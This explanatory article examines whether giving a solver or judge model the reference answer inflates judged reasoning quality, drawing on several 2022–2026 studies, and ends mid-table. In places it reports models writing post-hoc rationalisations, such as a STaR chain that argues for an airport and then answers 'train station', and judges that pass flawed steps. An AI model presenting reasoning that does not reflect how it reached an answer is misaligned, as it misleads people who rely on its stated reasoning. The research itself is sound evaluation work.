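# Does showing a model the correct answer inflate the judged quality of its reasoning chain?

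## What is being asked, and the terms needed to answer it

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, usually work through a hard question in writing before they answer it. The written steps make up a reasoning chain, also called a trace or a chain of thought, and the model that writes them is the solver. The judge is another model, or a person, that reads the chain and grades it. *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (Lee and Hockenmaier, 2025), a survey of the field, lists the usual formats: a judge may give one verdict on the whole chain, name the first wrong step, or grade a single step given the steps before it. A step-level score is a grade or label on one step.

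Many test questions come with a reference answer, which is the final answer the test's makers consider correct, without any working. A judge with the reference answer in its prompt is answer-aware, and a judge without it is answer-blind. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a judge that sees only a problem and a proof, and gives 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for sound logic with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for a fatal flaw. The judge in *Filtered Reasoning Score* (2026) receives the reference answer along with the chain and grades four qualities from 1 to 5. In *SCOPE-RL* (2026), the judge also has the correct answer while it labels each step as wrong, redundant, mechanical, useful or a needless retreat from a correct step. The prompt in *REFACT* (2026) ties the grades more closely to the answer, since three of the five should typically be 4 or 5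 if the final answer is correct and the evidence in the chain supports it, unless the judge finds a clear defect. The worry with all such designs is that the judge may give a chain higher marks than its steps deserve because the final answer is correct.

### A right answer from a wrong step

Suppose a solver has to simplify the fraction 16/64 and writes this chain:

1. The fraction is 16/64.
2. There is a 6 above the line and a 6 below it, so the sixes cancel.
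3. Therefore 16/64 = 1/4.

The answer is correct, but step 2 is invalid. Cancelling works for a factor that the numerator and denominator share, such as 16 here. The sixes are digits, one standing for six units and the other for six tens. Cancelling the sixes in 16/65 gives 1/5, which is wrong. Mathematicians call the cases where this method gives the right answer anomalous cancellation. Other examples are 19/95, 26/65 and 49/98.

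A judge that checks only the answer gives full marks because 1/4 matches the reference answer, while a judge that checks the steps passes step 1 and fails step 2. Step 3 is harder to grade because its equation is true but rests on an invalid move. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a set of expert-graded solutions to olympiad problems, counts any step that derives from an earlier mistake as wrong. *PROCESSBENCH* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) labels only the earliest error, on the grounds that the status of later steps is debatable.

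The choice affects any average over steps. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, define two ways of turning step-level scores into a score for a set of N chains:

Step validity rate = (1/N) × the sum, over all chains, of (valid steps ÷ total steps)

Verified solution rate = (chains in which every step is valid) ÷ N

Taken alone, the cancellation chain has an answer accuracy of 1 and a verified solution rate of 0. Its step validity rate is 1/3 if step 3 counts as invalid because it builds on the earlier error, and 2/3 if it does not.

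Quality can also mean more than one thing. Lee and Hockenmaier separate validity, meaning that a step contains no error, from utility, meaning that a step helps to reach the correct answer. Cancelling the sixes is invalid but has high utility. The reference answer is direct evidence about utility, so rewarding the cancellation is partly defensible when a judge has only a vague instruction to grade "quality".

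### Why people grade chains

Checking an answer takes much less work than checking an argument, and a good deal of model training relies on answer checking. Shao and colleagues at DeepSeek-AI give two reasons why this is not enough. A solver can reach the right answer through flawed logic or a lucky error, and a proof often has no final answer to check. Models trained with answer-based rewards still often wrote invalid proofs. Nwadike and colleagues add that a correct answer may come from recall, a familiar pattern or multi-step work, and that the answer alone does little to show which. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* that developers also train new models on reasoning chains from older ones and use chains to annotate datasets, so a bad step can spread.

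Flawed chains with correct answers are common enough to matter. Zheng and colleagues had mathematicians examine solutions from twelve open Qwen and Llama models. Among solutions with correct final answers, 3.5% contained an error on grade-school problems (the GSM8K dataset), 18.8% on the harder MATH set, and 32.2% and 51.8% on two sets of largely olympiad-level problems. Those models date from 2024, but stronger ones also produce flawed chains with correct answers. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues examined physics chains from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro and found an error in 24 of the 154 that ended correctly, or about 16%.

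### Two effects behind one question

"Showing a model the correct answer" can mean showing it to the solver or to the judge. A solver that already knows 16/64 equals 1/4 may write a better chain, or may cancel the sixes because that gives 1/4. A judge that knows the answer may score an existing chain more leniently. Ling and colleagues tested both under the single question of whether the correct answer improves reasoning. They used two benchmarks, PRMBench, in which the model acts as a judge and looks for wrong steps, and ROSCOE, which scores chains the model itself writes. A result on one may not hold on the other, so each effect needs its own formula.

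Write *x* for the question, *a* for the reference answer, *c* for a chain and *J* for the judge's score.

**Solver effect** = mean *J*(*x*, chains written with *a*) − mean *J*(*x*, chains written without *a*)

**Judge effect on chain *c*** = *J*(*x*, *c*, with *a*) − *J*(*x*, *c*, without *a*)

The solver effect is the difference in judged quality between chains when the judge and its prompt stay the same. The judge effect is the difference when the chain is identical and only the judge's prompt changes. Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, used the same kind of subtraction to isolate how seeing the solver's chain affects a judge's verdict on the answer. Their judges ruled on whether an answer was correct, with and without the chain.

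An experiment that gives the answer to both the solver and the judge measures the sum of the solver effect and the judge effect. Suppose an answer-blind judge gives chains written without the answer a mean score of 3.0 and chains written with it a mean of 3.5, and an answer-aware judge gives the second group a mean of 4.3. The total rise is 1.3 points, of which 0.5 is the solver effect and 0.8 is the mean judge effect on the answer-conditioned chains (those written by a solver that already had the answer). An experiment that produced only the 3.0 and the 4.3 could not separate the two effects.

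### When a higher score is inflation

A positive judge effect is inflation only to the extent that it raises a chain's score above its merit, the score it should receive under a stated rule for what counts as a good step. On a scale from 1 to 5, a chain that simplifies 16/64 properly by dividing top and bottom by 16 has a merit of 5. If an answer-blind judge gives it 3 and an answer-aware judge gives it 5, the judge effect is +2, and this corrects a score that was too low. If the cancellation chain has a merit of 2 and its score goes from 2 to 4, the judge effect is again +2, but all of it is inflation. If its score goes from 1 to 3 instead, one point is correction and the other is inflation.

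The solver effect can change the merit of the chains as well as their scores, because a solver that is shown the answer writes a different chain. If a solver shown 1/4 in advance drops the cancellation and uses the fact that 64 is four times 16, its chain deserves the higher score. Inflation is then the part of the rise in score that better steps do not explain, so measuring it requires both merits and scores for both groups of chains.

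Tu and colleagues' figures show why the outside standard is needed. On a set of factual questions, one small judge, Qwen3-8B, passed 57.8% of answers without the chains and 88.0% with them. Only 23.2% of the answers were correct, so the judge was too lenient without the chains and even more lenient with them. Without the 23.2% figure, we couldn't rule out that the judge had been too harsh and the chains had corrected it.

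For reasoning, the standard must cover the steps and come from a source other than the judge being tested. Nwadike and colleagues recommend mechanical checks where they exist, such as verifying arithmetic or running a proof checker, and treat a model's judgement against a rubric as weaker evidence. Agreement from a second model is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the two models' errors may not be independent. Kuai, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias*, examined 18 models from six families and found pairs that failed together more often than the difficulty of the questions could explain. This dependence had a correlation of about 0.5 with judges' over-endorsement of other models' answers.

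Human experts are the usual alternative, but they seldom work without the answer either. Zheng and colleagues gave their annotators the reference answers and solutions because people with doctoral-level training hesitated over olympiad problems without them. Yeadon and colleagues could also see the reference answer when they built their standard, and they acknowledge that this could make subtle errors easier to miss in chains that end correctly. If it did, some flawed chains are rated too highly in the standard, and estimates of inflation that rely on it will be too low.

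Merit also depends on the rule for counting errors. A chain might cancel the sixes, remark that this is not allowed, and then divide by 16. Under the instructions in *OPV* (2025), a step counts as correct if the solver later corrects it, so this chain passes. Yeadon and colleagues mark the earliest false assertion even if the solver repairs it, so the same chain fails at step 2. The rules also differ on gaps. Zheng and colleagues count a missing but necessary justification as an error, while Yeadon and colleagues do not fault a plausible claim just for lacking support. An experiment can use any of these rules, as long as it applies the same one on both sides of the subtraction.

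### Which chains tell the two kinds of checking apart

A reasoning chain's answer can be right or wrong, and its steps can be sound or flawed, which makes four combinations. The last column of the table gives the number of each among the 237 physics chains in Yeadon and colleagues' experiment.

| Final answer | Steps | Example for 16/64 | Judge that checks only the answer | Judge that checks the steps | Physics chains |
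|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Sound | Divide top and bottom by 16, get 1/4 | Pass | Pass | 130 |
| Right | Flawed | Cancel the sixes, get 1/4 | Pass | Flag | 24 |
| Wrong | Flawed | Divide by 16, take 64 ÷ 16 to be 3, get 1/3 | Flag | Flag | 83 |
| Wrong | Sound | None, unless the reference answer is wrong | Flag | Pass | 0 |

The two judges agree on 213 of the 237 chains. They would also disagree on a chain with sound steps and a wrong answer, but valid steps from true premises do not lead to a false conclusion, so this combination appears only when the reference answer is wrong, the question is ambiguous or the annotators have missed something. Zheng and colleagues found it in under 1% of cases and discarded them. Flawed chains with correct answers are therefore the only practical test of whether a judge reads the steps. Withholding the reference answer does not guarantee that a judge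 will read them, because it can solve the problem itself. *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026) reports such a case, in which the judge confirmed the answer and passed steps in scrambled order.

### Measuring how well a judge finds errors

Plain accuracy flatters a lenient judge when most chains are clean. Take 100 chains, 80 clean and 20 flawed. A judge that passes everything is right 80% of the time and has found nothing. Balanced accuracy avoids this by averaging two shares:

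Balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of flawed chains flagged + share of clean chains passed)

The judge that passes everything scores ½ × (0 + 1) = 0.5, which is chance level. A judge that flags 15 of the 20 flawed chains and passes 72 of the 80 clean ones scores ½ × (0.75 + 0.90) = 0.825.

A judge's agreement with the truth and its balanced accuracy can move in opposite directions. Tu and colleagues had Qwen3-8B judge 500 answers to grade-school problems, 470 of which were correct. When they showed it the chains behind the answers, its agreement with the truth rose from 75.2% to 94.6%. But their percentages imply that it caught only 4 of the 30 wrong answers, down from 18, and that its balanced accuracy fell from about 0.68 to 0.57.

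First-error localisation is a harder test because the judge has to identify the earliest wrong step. Yeadon and colleagues report it as a share of all flawed chains, so missing the error and picking the wrong step both count as failures. If the judge in the example identifies the right step in 9 of the 15 flawed chains it flags, its localisation score is 9/20, or 0.45. A judge that flags the 16/64 chain but picks step 3 gets credit for detection but not for localisation. On the olympiad solutions of Pandit and colleagues, GPT-5 had a balanced accuracy of 89.7% at judging whether a whole solution was correct, but 70.6% at identifying the first error. Gemini 2.5 Pro dropped from 85.7% to 52.5%.

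An answer-aware judge can get a high balanced accuracy just by comparing final answers. Suppose a checker never reads the steps and flags a chain exactly when its final answer differs from the reference answer. On the physics chains, it passes all 130 clean ones and flags 83 of the 107 flawed ones, for a balanced accuracy of ½ × (1 + 0.776) = 0.888. It misses all 24 flawed chains with correct answers, and it cannot locate an error in any chain. Only separate results on those 24 chains would show that a judge was comparing answers instead of checking the reasoning.

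## A direct test with and without the answer in the prompt

Ling and colleagues tested this directly in a pilot study for their paper, posted in April 2026 and later revised. They compared results from a prompt with and without one added line giving the correct answer. They used four models from their makers' smaller and cheaper ranges: OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-5.4-nano, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite.

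The pilot measures the solver effect and the judge effect in separate experiments. In the solver experiment, each model wrote chains for 125 problems from each of four datasets, and the chains were scored with ROSCOE, a set of automatic metrics that use a fixed formula in place of a judge. In the judge experiment, each model checked existing solutions step by step, on 200 items from each of three error categories in PRMBench. The steps were identical with and without the answer, so only the judge's prompt differed. No chain was both written and judged with the answer.

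### How ROSCOE scores a chain

*ROSCOE* (Golovneva, Chen and colleagues, 2022) aims to score reasoning without a reference solution. Most of the scores that matter here measure how closely the chain resembles the problem. An embedding model turns each sentence into a vector, a list of numbers that defines a direction in space. Sentences with related content have vectors that point in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

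Write *h* for a chain of *N* steps and *s* for a problem of *T* sentences. The alignment of one step looks for the sentence in the problem that resembles it most:

align(*h*ᵢ → *s*) = [1 + maxⱼ cos(*h*ᵢ, *s*ⱼ)] / 2

Faithfulness is the mean alignment over the steps:

Faithfulness = (1/*N*) × Σᵢ align(*h*ᵢ → *s*)

Step informativeness also runs the comparison in the other direction, from each sentence of the problem to the chain, and averages the two:

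Step informativeness = ½ × [(1/*T*) × Σⱼ align(*s*ⱼ → *h*) + (1/*N*) × Σᵢ align(*h*ᵢ → *s*)]

Chain informativeness measures the similarity between the whole chain and the whole problem as [1 + cos(*h*, *s*)] / 2. Ling and colleagues pooled these three scores with a grammar score in their significance tests.

None of the formulas measures whether a step follows from the steps before it. A chain that repeated the problem sentence by sentence would have a faithfulness of 1, while a valid step that derives something new can lose points because its wording differs from the problem's. In one of Ling and colleagues' examples, a solver has to decide whether a ship, the TS Leda, was not Norwegian. The problem states that some ships that are quiet and good at sea have powerful steam turbine engines. The solver concludes that the TS Leda has such engines, which doesn't follow from a statement about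 some ships. But the step repeats most of that statement's words, so a similarity score is unlikely to penalize it. The chain still reaches the right verdict, because the problem also states outright that the ship was Norwegian.

Golovneva and colleagues used Somers' D, a rank correlation that runs from −1 to 1, to compare their scores with errors that human experts had marked. On the grade-school arithmetic problems of GSM8K, the alignment scores reached at most 0.39 with their own embedding model and 0.50 with another, even after they picked the error type with the highest correlation. Without a reference solution, the scores did not reliably detect a deleted step. Yet a missing step was the most common error the experts found in all four datasets that Ling and colleagues later used, affecting 81 of 200 GSM8K chains and 99 of 195 CosmosQA chains. Those chains date from 2022 or earlier,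 and current models may make a different mix of errors.

### Chains written with the answer

The solver experiment produced no common direction. The table gives the change in the pooled score when the prompt included the correct answer.

| Dataset | Task | Form of the answer | Change with the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| CosmosQA | Questions about everyday stories | A full sentence | Up 0.004 to 0.009 for all four models |
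| GSM8K | Arithmetic word problems | A number | Down 0.003 to 0.010 for all four models |
| eSNLI | Whether one sentence follows from another | One of three labels | No significant change |
| DROP | Questions that need counting or comparing | A name, number or short phrase | Down 0.002 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, otherwise no significant change |

The rise on CosmosQA looks at first like evidence that the answer helps. Ling and colleagues trace most of it to the way ROSCOE scored the chains:

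1. The correct option is part of the text with which ROSCOE compares each step.
2. The solver that has the answer sees this same option in its prompt, along with an instruction to end by stating the answer.
3. It copies the option into its chain.
4. ROSCOE finds a near-perfect match, so the alignment of that step approaches 1.
5. The average for the chain rises, even if every other step stays the same.

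A single copied sentence can raise faithfulness by more than the 0.01 to 0.02 increases seen on CosmosQA. Suppose that all five steps of a chain have an alignment of 0.80. If the last step becomes an exact copy of the option, faithfulness rises from 0.80 to (4 × 0.80 + 1)/5 = 0.84. The copied step also raises step informativeness in both directions, because it matches the option and the option matches it.

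A solver that hasn't seen the answer may reach the same conclusion in different words. The conclusion is equally good either way, so the extra points for copying the answer's wording are inflation, which the metric produces even if no judge becomes more lenient. The solver may also pick a wrong option. The chain written with the answer then scores higher partly because its conclusion is correct, which is a real difference, but more in the answer than in the steps.

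ROSCOE's other scores provide little evidence of better reasoning on CosmosQA. Chain informativeness and grammar stayed level or fell slightly. A score for whether any step contradicts the problem rose for GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite and fell for the other two models. Scoring the same chains against the passage and question, without the correct option, would show how much of the rise remains. Researchers have developed metrics for written rationales that correct for this kind of leakage.

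The answers in the other datasets give the model less to copy, since a number or a one-word label adds little to the similarity between a sentence and a story. This is consistent with scores not rising on those datasets.

The fall on GSM8K is hard to interpret because individual scores moved in opposite directions. GSM8K comes with human-written solutions, so Ling and colleagues could also compute scores that compare a chain with a reference chain, although they left these out of the pooled test. One of these scores measures how well the solver's chain covers the steps in the reference chain. It improved by 0.02 to 0.04 for all four models when they had the answer, which is more than the pooled score fell. A score for whether steps contradict one another got worse for all four.

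Longer chains could explain both changes. An extra step can improve but never worsen the best match for each reference step, and it also creates more pairs of steps in which ROSCOE might detect a contradiction. If the solvers wrote more steps when they had the answer, the two scores would move in opposite directions even if no step got better or worse. Comparing the lengths of the chains would test this. For now, the GSM8K result supports only the claim that chains written with the answer resembled the problem slightly less, not that their reasoning was worse.

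### Steps judged with the answer

The judge experiment has a firmer standard because PRMBench labels each step as correct or erroneous. In *PRMBENCH*, Song, Su and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o rewrite correct solutions to competition mathematics problems so that they contained errors. The solutions average 13.4 steps, of which 2.1 are erroneous. Volunteers checked a tenth of the items and judged the changes correct and reasonable in over 92% of them.

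PRMBench has three categories. Simplicity covers redundant steps and circular arguments. Soundness covers false statements, contradictions between steps, rules applied where they do not hold, and overconfident errors. Sensitivity covers missing conditions, subtly altered statements, and some alternative solutions that contain no error.

Ling and colleagues asked each judge to score every step for validity and redundancy. In the answer-aware condition, the prompt included the final answer from the unaltered solution but no instructions on how to use it. They compared the judges on accuracy over all steps, accuracy in locating the first error, and F1, which combines the share of passed steps that are correct with the share of correct steps that the judge passes.

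Of the 12 combinations of model and category, 11 showed no significant change. The exception was DeepSeek-V4-Flash on Simplicity, where including the answer in the prompt raised the pooled score by 0.02. In a separate test across all three categories, GPT-5.4-nano's F1 fell from 0.756 to 0.735.

These measures don't show directly whether a judge became more lenient. A lenient judge passes more erroneous steps, so its accuracy on erroneous steps falls while its accuracy on correct steps holds steady or rises. A stricter judge shows the reverse. The appendix to the study reports the two accuracies separately:

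| Judge | Correct steps passed, answer-blind | Correct steps passed, answer-aware | Erroneous steps flagged, answer-blind | Erroneous steps flagged, answer-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 85% | 85% | 58% | 56% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 73% | 69% | 58% | 64% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 87% | 89% | 51% | 56% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 82% | 83% | 61% | 61% |

Only o4-mini became more lenient overall, and only by two percentage points. If the sample resembles PRMBench as a whole, it contains about 1,260 erroneous steps, so two points is about 25 steps. GPT-5.4-nano became stricter with both correct and erroneous steps. DeepSeek-V4-Flash became more accurate on both, and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite barely changed.

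The breakdown by category shows one clearer case of leniency. On Simplicity, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite flagged 65% of erroneous steps without the answer and 59% with it, while the share of correct steps it passed rose from 73% to 76%. But accuracy on erroneous steps rose in 8 of the 12 combinations and fell in the other 4. If the correct answer generally made judges overlook errors, accuracy should have fallen in most of them.

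All four judges were already much better at accepting correct steps than at catching erroneous ones. Song and colleagues had found the same imbalance in earlier models. GPT-4o correctly judged 82.9% of correct steps and 58.2% of erroneous ones. For ReasonEval-7B, a model trained to score steps, the figures were 95.5% and 21.2%. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's improvement on erroneous steps therefore corrects some of its existing leniency.

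The averages may still hide inflation on the chains where it is most likely. A judge that sees the reference answer can tell that something has gone wrong if an altered solution ends in a wrong answer, but it might assume the steps are sound if the final answer is still right. Ling and colleagues did not report these cases separately, so gains on one could cancel losses on the other. Simplicity is the closest match to flawed chains with correct answers, because a redundant step normally leaves the final answer intact. The results there were mixed, and an unnecessary step is a milder fault than an invalid one. Yeadon and colleagues' physics experiment tests the question more directly, because its chains contain solvers' own errors and it separates those with correct answers.

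### How far the statistics can be trusted

Ling and colleagues pooled the differences for each combination of model and dataset or category. Each pool had 600 differences in the judge experiment (200 items on three measures) and 500 in the solver experiment (125 problems on four scores). They then applied the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences by size and compares the ranks of the increases with those of the decreases.

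The test treats every difference as independent, but the scores for one chain are related. Faithfulness even appears as half of step informativeness. If *m* scores per item have an average correlation of *ρ*, the variance of their mean is larger than the test assumes by a factor of

1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*

With four scores and a correlation of 1/3, the factor is 2, so the 500 differences contain about as much information as 250 independent ones. The GSM8K p-value for o4-mini would then rise from 0.003 to about 0.04, and the one for GPT-5.4-nano from 0.030 to about 0.12, which is no longer significant. The CosmosQA results, all with p below 0.001, would remain significant. The actual correlations could be higher or lower.

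Ling and colleagues defend the pooling by arguing that all the measures run from 0 to 1, so none dominates by scale. This does not address independence, and even the claim about scale is doubtful. First-error localisation is either right or wrong on each item, so it can change only by 1. Accuracy on a 13-step solution changes by about 0.08 when the judge changes its verdict on one step. The changes in localisation therefore take the highest ranks in the combined list.

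Pooling can also hide a change in behaviour. On Simplicity, GPT-5.4-nano became noticeably stricter when shown the answer. It flagged 60% of erroneous steps, up from 52%, but passed only 62% of correct ones, down from 70%. Its first-error localisation improved by 0.07, while its step accuracy and F1 each fell by 0.05. These three changes nearly cancel, and the pooled test showed no significant difference.

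The one significant PRMBench result is weak as well. Its effect size, the mean difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences, is 0.05. With 600 differences, a t-test would give a statistic of about 0.05 × √600 = 1.2, well below the usual threshold of about 2. The result is significant only in the rank test, and it is one of 12 comparisons. If showing the answer had no effect and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be 46%.

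The other 11 results do not prove that the answer has no effect either. The figures for DeepSeek-V4-Flash imply a standard deviation of about 0.4, which gives a margin of error of about 0.03 on the mean difference. A comparison with that much variation could easily miss a change of two points.

The ROSCOE effects are even smaller. Golovneva and colleagues fixed the random seed when they computed their scores because the embedding-based ones otherwise varied by about 0.01, as much as the largest pooled change in the solver experiment. Averaging over many chains would reduce this variation if it is independent across chains. But a change of 0.01 in textual similarity is too small to be much evidence about reasoning, even if it is statistically significant.

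### Whether the flaws are structural

Ling and colleagues draw a broad conclusion from the pilot. They argue that if showing a model the correct answer doesn't consistently improve its reasoning, the flaws must come from the structure of the reasoning, not from uncertainty about the answer, and the remedy has to address that structure.

Part of this is plausible. The solver in the TS Leda example reached the right verdict but still made an invalid inference, so showing it the verdict would have given it no new information about that step. Zheng and colleagues' finding that many solutions with correct answers contain errors supports this too. But this evidence does not depend on the pilot, and the pilot adds less to it than the conclusion suggests.

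The judge experiment provides almost no evidence about why solvers make errors, because GPT-4o inserted the errors deliberately and the four models only looked for them. The solver experiment is relevant, but its pooled scores measure similarity and grammar, so they could stay the same even if showing solvers the answer had removed many invalid steps.

The solver may also have gained little from seeing the answer because it could already solve most of the problems unaided. In preliminary runs, GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite were close to the maximum accuracy on GSM8K, so Ling and colleagues dropped it from their later benchmark. A stronger test would use problems that the solver usually gets wrong, and would report results separately for those it gets right without help.

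Even a reliable null result could have explanations other than structure. A solver might lack a fact or method that the final answer does not supply, or make an arithmetic error. The answer might also improve some chains but lead the solver to force others towards the known result, so that the average hardly changes.

Any support for the structural explanation would have to come from CRAFT, the remedy that Ling and colleagues propose. CRAFT generates five chains for a problem, finds the steps and connections they share, and writes a new chain from those. Its chains scored higher than ordinary ones on ROSCOE's faithfulness measure in all eight combinations of model and dataset. But the prompts for writing the new chains include instructions to state facts and conditions in the problem's own words, which the faithfulness measure rewards, so the score could rise without any improvement in the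 logic, as with the copied answers on CosmosQA.

CRAFT does not separate the effect of structure from the effect of knowing the answer either. Its prompts for the final step include the answer that most of the five chains reached, usually as a suggestion to check, but some configurations tell the model to "Generate reasoning that rigorously leads to this conclusion." CRAFT also reached more correct final answers than the strongest competing method in seven of the eight combinations, five of them by a significant margin. That is better evidence that the method works, but final answers alone cannot show that the reasoning steps improved.

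## Chains written backwards from a known answer

Some CRAFT prompts ask a solver for reasoning that leads to a given conclusion. A solver that already has the answer can write steps to justify it, rather than having to derive an answer from the question.

Suppose that showing the answer *a* simply restricted the solver to chains that end in *a*. If P(*c* | *x*) is the probability that it writes chain *c* for question *x*, Bayes' rule gives

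P(*c* | *x*, *a*) = P(*c* | *x*) × P(*a* | *x*, *c*) / P(*a* | *x*)

The factor P(*a* | *x*, *c*) depends on the answer the chain reaches, not on whether its steps are valid. Suppose a solver that hasn't seen the answer writes 100 chains to simplify 16/64. Twenty reach 1/4 by dividing the top and bottom by 16, five reach 1/4 by cancelling the sixes, which is invalid, and 75 make some error and reach other answers. Showing the answer removes the 75, so the share of sound chains rises from 20% to 80%. This is a real improvement, but a fifth of the chains that reach 1/4 are still flawed, the same share as before.

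Real solvers can do worse than this because they write one word at a time. They can write steps that lead to a different answer and then state the known one anyway. Researchers call the result post-hoc rationalisation, meaning a chain written to justify an answer rather than to work it out.

### Rationalisation in STaR

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, made writing backwards a deliberate part of training. They wanted to teach GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, to reason in writing from only a few example chains. Each round of their method works as follows:

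1. The model writes a chain and an answer for every training question.
2. A filter keeps the chains that end in the correct answer.
3. For each question it got wrong, the model receives the correct answer as a hint and writes a new chain. This is the rationalisation step.
4. The filter keeps the new chains that end in the correct answer and removes the hint from the prompt.
5. The original model trains on all the chains that remain, and the next round begins with the trained model.

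Because step 4 removes the hint, the training data present a chain written backwards as if the model had solved the problem unaided.

Rationalisation raised accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions with five options each, from 68.8% to 72.5%. It added chains for 8.5% of the training questions. On GSM8K it added chains for only 0.5%, and accuracy rose from 10.1% to 10.7%. Both the accuracy scores and the filter check only final answers. Checking only the answer works reasonably well for sums of long numbers, because a wrong step nearly always gives a wrong total, but on CommonsenseQA a random guess passes the filter one time in five.

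Zelikman and colleagues published some of the flawed chains that got through. One question asks where Billy might have been when he bought coffee and waited for his wife to arrive from France. The reference answer is a train station. The model, which had seen hints during training, gave reasoning that supports a different option, writing that an airport is a place where people wait for flights. It then concluded, "Therefore, the answer is train station."

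In the STaR paper, 20 crowd workers also ranked chains by how well each chain justified the correct answer. The workers were 30% more likely to rank a STaR chain above one from the untrained model. But the STaR chains came from a version without rationalisation (writing chains backwards from the known answer), so the result does not show whether chains written that way are good.

### Teachers that see the solution

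Developers still have many more questions with answers than questions with good reasoning chains, so some give a model both the question and the answer and ask it to fill in the reasoning. They then train a second model, the student, on these chains. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* that the student has to work without the answer, although the model that wrote the chains could see it.

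*Self-Distilled Reasoner* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) introduced on-policy self-distillation, which uses the answer differently. One model acts as both teacher and student. The student sees only the problem and writes a chain. The teacher's prompt contains a worked solution and an instruction to understand it and then solve the problem in its own way. At every point in the student's chain, the teacher computes how likely each possible next token (a word or part of a word) would be, without writing anything itself. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

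In one version of the method, each token of the student's chain receives the score

log *p*(token | problem, solution, chain so far) − log *p*(token | problem, chain so far)

This resembles the judge effect, applied to single tokens. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026), a review of the method, describes the score as the pointwise mutual information between the token and the solution. The score is positive if the token makes the solution more likely and negative if it makes the solution less likely. Words such as "wait" and "maybe" tend to get negative scores, because a model that has the solution has little to reconsider.

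*Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (Kaur, Ri and colleagues, 2026) gives examples from a small Qwen3 student and a larger Qwen3 teacher. In a chain that was heading for a wrong answer, the teacher with answer information discouraged doubt where it was needed, scoring "But" at −1.96 and "wait" at −4.97. If the logarithms are natural, the teacher gave "wait" a probability about 140 times lower than the student did. In another chain, which ended correctly, the teacher scored a "but" at −12.70.

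Kaur and colleagues then trained five "thinking" models, which write long chains before answering, with teachers that were given worked solutions. Average accuracy on competition mathematics fell for all five. The largest fall was for Qwen3-1.7B, from 37.2% to 30.8%, a relative drop of 17%. A control with a larger teacher suggests that the solution caused the drop. Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy rose to 39.2% when that teacher had no solution and fell to 35.0% when it had one. The teacher with the solution also reduced the student's use of "wait" from 3.85 to 2.54 times per 1,000 tokens, while the teacher without it left the rate almost unchanged.

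The losses appeared when the models had room for long chains. When chains were limited to a short length, the trained models often did as well as before or better. Kaur and colleagues do not claim that the missing words of doubt caused the losses. *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?* (2026) lists two other possible obstacles: a preference for the supplied solution, and changes in probability that give no useful credit to particular tokens.

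Researchers also disagree about which information is most harmful to show a teacher. Robert and Qader tentatively rank the bare final answer as the riskiest, because the student cannot reconstruct it. Kaur and colleagues found that the final answer alone did less damage than a full worked solution. Some of the benefit of self-distillation may not depend on having the right solution. *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026) supports an earlier finding that even a solution to a different problem can improve the student.

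### Three measures of anchoring

Peng and colleagues measure how strongly a chain depends on the answer its writer could see, a dependence they call anchoring. The "answer" in their experiments is usually a chatbot's complete reply to a user, not a single number.

Lexical anchoring is the share of the answer's distinctive words that appear in the chain. It ignores very common words and words that already occur in the question:

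Lexical anchoring = Σ_w idf(*w*) × min(count of *w* in *c*, count of *w* in *a*) ÷ Σ_w idf(*w*) × (count of *w* in *a*)

The weight idf(*w*) is larger for rarer words. If an answer has two distinctive words with weights 3 and 1, and the chain contains only the first, the score is 3/4.

Trajectory anchoring measures how much easier the answer makes it to predict the chain's next token. It uses entropy, *H*, which is 0 when the next token is certain and grows with uncertainty. For a chain of *T* tokens,

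Trajectory anchoring = (1/*T*) × Σₜ [*H*(next token | *x*, chain so far) − *H*(next token | *x*, *a*, chain so far)]

If two continuations are equally likely without the answer, the entropy is 1 bit. If the answer raises the probability of one of them to 90%, the entropy falls to 0.47 bits, so this position contributes 0.53 bits. Peng and colleagues computed this difference at five points in each chain instead of at every token.

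Probabilistic anchoring works in the other direction and measures how much easier the chain makes it to predict the answer. If ℓ is the average log-probability of the answer's tokens,

Probabilistic anchoring = [ℓ(*a* | *x*, *c*) − ℓ(*a* | *x*)] ÷ [−ℓ(*a* | *x*)]

with results below 0 set to 0. If the average is −2 bits given the question alone and −1.5 bits given the chain as well, the score is 0.5/2 = 0.25.

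None of the three metrics measures whether the steps are valid. A good chain should make its answer easier to predict, so some probabilistic anchoring is desirable. But when simplifying 16/64, dividing the top and bottom by 16 and invalidly cancelling the sixes both make 1/4 almost certain, so both chains would score close to 1. The probabilistic measure is more informative for long replies, where a chain can work out what to say without containing most of the details.

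### Telling the solver to hide the answer

An obvious remedy is to tell the solver not to reveal the answer until the end. Peng and colleagues compared this instruction with a more threatening version, a neutral prompt, and their own method. In their method, the solver first outlines labelled steps, such as planning, inference and evaluation, without specific values, then expands the outline into a chain. The solver can see the answer throughout. The scores below come from Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, on a scale where 0 represents chains written without the answer and roughly 50 is the median of the four methods.

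| Prompt | Lexical | Trajectory | Probabilistic |
|---|---|---|---|
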